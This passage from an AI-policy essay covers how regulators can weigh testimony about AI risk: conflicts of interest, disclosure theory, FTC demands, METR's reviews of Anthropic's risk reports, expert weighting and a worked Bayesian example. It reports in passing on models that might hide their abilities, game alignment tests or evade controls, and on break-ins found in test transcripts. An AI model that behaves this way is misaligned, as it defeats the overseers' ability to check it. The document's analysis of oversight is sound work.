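An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's advice or decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for disclosing their conflicts of interest too late. WHO had convened the review, which gives some reason to doubt the findings, though the criticism suggests that the committee was not trying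 to please WHO.

The advisers' warnings may have been reasonable even though the outcome was mild, because early reports from Mexico were alarming. The pandemic still killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, according to a later estimate by a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. WHO's mistake was to hide ties that it could have managed openly. When reporters found them, the public could not tell whether the advisers had only done ordinary consulting or had corrupted WHO's decisions. Such doubts can weaken the public trust that a health agency needs when it issues its next warning.

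### Expert panels on AI

The European Union's AI Act sets fairly strict rules for its scientific panel of up to 60 experts, which can alert regulators to dangerous general-purpose models. Each expert must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models, and must publish a declaration of interests. The United Nations panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, which makes it harder for one company or government to dominate the panel.

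The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence, relies more on balance. Bengio chairs it. About thirty governments and international organisations nominate advisers, and companies may comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Bengio also runs LawZero, a non-profit he started in 2025 to build safer AI with money from donors who worry about the technology. LawZero will find it easier to raise money if governments are worried too. Excluding only company employees from a panel would not remove this kind of stake, because Bengio works for no frontier developer.

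Panels that exclude everyone with industry money would have few people to choose from. Casper and colleagues cite a count by Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. Many of the rest have never worked with the largest models. A panel free of industry money could therefore be poorly informed and rely on the companies to explain what it was examining.

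The cancer agency's compromise seems the best fit. Engineers from OpenAI or Google could explain their results to the panel, then leave before people with fewer ties wrote the conclusions. The panel should treat a researcher from a campaign group the same way if the group's donations depend on the answer. This works only if panel members know enough to ask the engineers good questions, so a government that wants independent experts will probably have to pay some people to become experts.

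### When silence is bad news

A panel does not have to trust a witness who hands over evidence that the panel can check. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, the panel can also learn from a witness who refuses to hand over evidence.

Suppose a regulator knows that every company has measured how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If everyone kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, 50. Any company with a score below 50 would then gain by publishing. Only companies above 50 would stay silent, so the regulator would assume 75 for them, and those between 50 and 75 would publish too. The regulator's estimate for silent companies would rise to 87.5 and eventually to 100. Every company would therefore publish except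 possibly the worst, and the regulator should treat silence as a score of 100.

This process, which economists call unravelling, stops early if the regulator does not know whether a company has the evidence. Suppose only half of the companies have tested their models, so a silent company may have no score to report. Companies with scores above about 59 will then keep quiet, and the regulator's best estimate for every silent company is 59. About 41% of the companies that ran the test are hiding the result, and they make up 29% of the silent ones.

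A company may also avoid testing so that it has no bad results to hide. A law that makes companies publish their results without making them run tests could therefore reduce what regulators know. Companies can have honest reasons to withhold information too, since details of a biological weapons test could help a terrorist and details of a training method could help a competitor.

Readers also tend to judge silence too generously. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants who knew a number could reveal it or stay silent. They often kept unfavourable numbers to themselves, and the people who had to guess those numbers did not take silence as a bad enough sign.

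A regulator can apply the same reasoning to campaigners. A group that says a model helped its staff plan an attack, but will not show the transcript to an official with security clearance, is less credible than one that will. In both cases the regulator needs to know which records exist, whether the witness can show them safely, and which conclusion the witness wants the regulator to reach.

### Government tests and compulsory demands

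Governments that test models themselves do not have to guess what a company's silence means. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the public did not have to wait for Anthropic to disclose it. But the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models, and a tester who depends on voluntary access may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. Even with that power, officials' own interests can affect what they test for and publish.

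Officials can also compel a company to produce documents. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that federal agencies use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify, which House Democrats had no power to do.

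Companies can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, but they cannot ignore it, because the agency can go to court to enforce it. Asking for marketing materials and incident records together was sensible because investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its engineers wrote at the time. A discrepancy between those records is much harder to explain away than a difference between two speeches.

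The demands will probably reveal little about extinction, because the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers and generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the administration has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic. This gives a company reason to fear that its documents will be used selectively, though it does not make them less informative.

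The FTC's investigation began before the worst of the year's incidents became public. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates it to the summer. The investigation also covers the evaluation group METR, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026), *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. Investigators have good reason to ask an evaluator what it saw. But a long legal demand will burden a small non-profit more than it will burden Anthropic, and companies might tell evaluators less if they expect the FTC to read it.

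### METR's review of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had set out the claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August as a chain of narrower claims, such as that its models probably could not hide strong abilities and that existing safeguards would probably catch most harmful behaviour. This structure makes criticism easier because a reviewer can say which step fails.

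Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight and could not inspect Anthropic's systems as its employees can. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

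The public could not have reached all of these conclusions, because the internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the published one. Those examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A senator who read only the published report would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after showing the company a draft. That counts in Anthropic's favour. But the power to veto limits what readers can infer from the whole series of reviews, because they can't be sure that a more critical one would have been published.

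By then Anthropic had promised better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's first results, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, appeared on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

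METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This avoids the worst problem with silence, because readers know that the evidence exists and that outsiders have seen it. They still cannot check METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For that review it saw full drafts, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not negligible. The table covers the later reviews. The first two are the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, and a May review of the company's February report (METR, 2026). The last is the *Review of the "Risks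 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published with the November assessment.

| Review | What METR saw | Did it accept Anthropic's overall conclusion? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by models | Full report and other private material | Yes | Weak support for several narrower claims |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and other private material | Yes, because of later evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
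| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | Low risk owed more to limited abilities than to safeguards |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Yes | Models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. A reviewer that depended on the company might agree whatever it found, so this is weaker evidence than agreement from an inspector whom Anthropic could not remove. METR's reservations deserve more weight, because it risked its access by publishing them. In May, for example, METR reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also said that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

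*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees, and it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. It recently received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its arrangement with them.

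These facts establish a conflict of interest. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, since Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators. But the comparison is poor while Anthropic chooses its own supervisor. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in it and to be financially and operationally independent. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's continuing permission to work does not fully meet that standard. OpenAI's dismissal of researchers after a dispute about contact with METR further shows the need for a legal right of access.

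The reviews have still been useful. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. While collecting records for METR in August, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Staff found the mistake because of an outside request for records, without METR having to catch the company hiding anything.

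Verification also needs claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass tests. If only METR sees the evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, which at least lets readers compare the companies.

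### Weighting witnesses by their record

Officials can also ignore motives and look at how often a witness has been right. Roger Cooke developed a formal method for this at Delft University of Technology and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts first ask each expert questions whose answers the analysts know, or will soon learn, but the expert does not know. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45%, between the middle and high figures 45%, and above the high figure 5%.

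Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers in the four ranges. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were accurate would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert actually did. Someone with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, which is good. An overconfident expert with 5 in each range scores about 0.0001. The method then sets

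weight = calibration × informativeness

and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so that an expert cannot win by saying that anything might happen.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in 2017, using some questions to set the experts' weights and the others to check them. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33. Cooke has an interest in that result, but other researchers can repeat the calculation.

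The method's great advantage for risk testimony is that a billionaire and a volunteer answer the same test questions. But people may answer those questions honestly and still distort their answer to the one that matters to them. A chip executive could predict next year's benchmark scores very well and then mislead a committee about export controls. Some test questions should therefore involve the same stake, such as how many serious incidents developers will report to California next year.

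Regulators should also consider companies' past verdicts on themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In August the company downgraded a verdict it had published in February. It deserves credit for the correction, but regulators should remember that the original verdict was too reassuring.

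Scoring experts' forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster have a probability of about 90% on the first estimate and 99% on the second. Such a decade therefore favours the second expert by a ratio of only about 1.1, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will survive to score the forecasts.

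Checking witnesses' short-term accuracy may not help much either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked near-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had given much lower estimates of extinction risk than specialists. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by that year and AI experts 8.6%. But participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no meaningful relationship with their views on extinction. A good record is a reason to trust a witness on similar questions, and few questions are much like extinction.

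### A procedure for one claim

A regulator can combine these methods without deciding whether a witness is honest. For example, it could apply them to the post in which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. The figures below are invented to show the method.

1. **Write down the claim and a starting estimate.** The claim is that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036, with a probability of 10%. A disaster that kills a million people would be a different claim. Before reading the testimony, the regulator puts the chance at 1%.

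2. **Split the claim into parts.** Hubinger's figure might mean a 50% chance that somebody builds AI capable of overpowering humanity, a 40% chance that it then escapes control and acts against people, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplied together, they give 10%. The regulator should ask Hubinger for his own figures.

3. **List the stake in each part.** Belief in very capable AI helps Anthropic's share price. As head of an alignment team, Hubinger gains if officials think that control is difficult but possible with more money. He has no obvious stake in whether a disaster would leave survivors, but there is also very little evidence about it.

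4. **Find someone who gains from the opposite answer.** LeCun, whose company is betting against language models, could challenge the first part. A company that sells AI agents to banks could challenge the second. Both should see the evidence that Hubinger relies on, and all of them should give the best evidence against their own view.

5. **Get the records.** The regulator asks for measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and for the transcripts of incidents in which models evaded controls. If a company refuses to produce something it certainly has, and an inspector with clearance could read it safely, the regulator should assume that it is bad news.

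6. **Check earlier forecasts.** Predictions that have come due can help with the first two parts. The regulator should not use them to judge the third.

7. **Update once for each independent source.** Suppose Hubinger's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the estimate from 1% to 1.5%. Colleagues who repeat it add almost nothing. The company selling AI agents then admits, against its interest, that it cannot reliably control them. A ratio of 2 for that admission raises the estimate to 2.9%. Incident records that an outside examiner has confirmed have a ratio of 3 and raise it to 8.3%. If the records had shown the controls working, with a ratio of 1/3, the estimate would have gone back to 1%.

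8. **Compare the result with what each rule requires.** In the earlier example, audits with strict liability were worth their cost if the chance of the danger was above 3.3%. Hubinger's testimony would not justify them alone, nor would the company's admission, but the confirmed records would. A rule that makes companies keep and share such records costs less and could be worth adopting at 1%. The regulator should publish the estimate and the reasons for it, and set a date to repeat the exercise with newer models.
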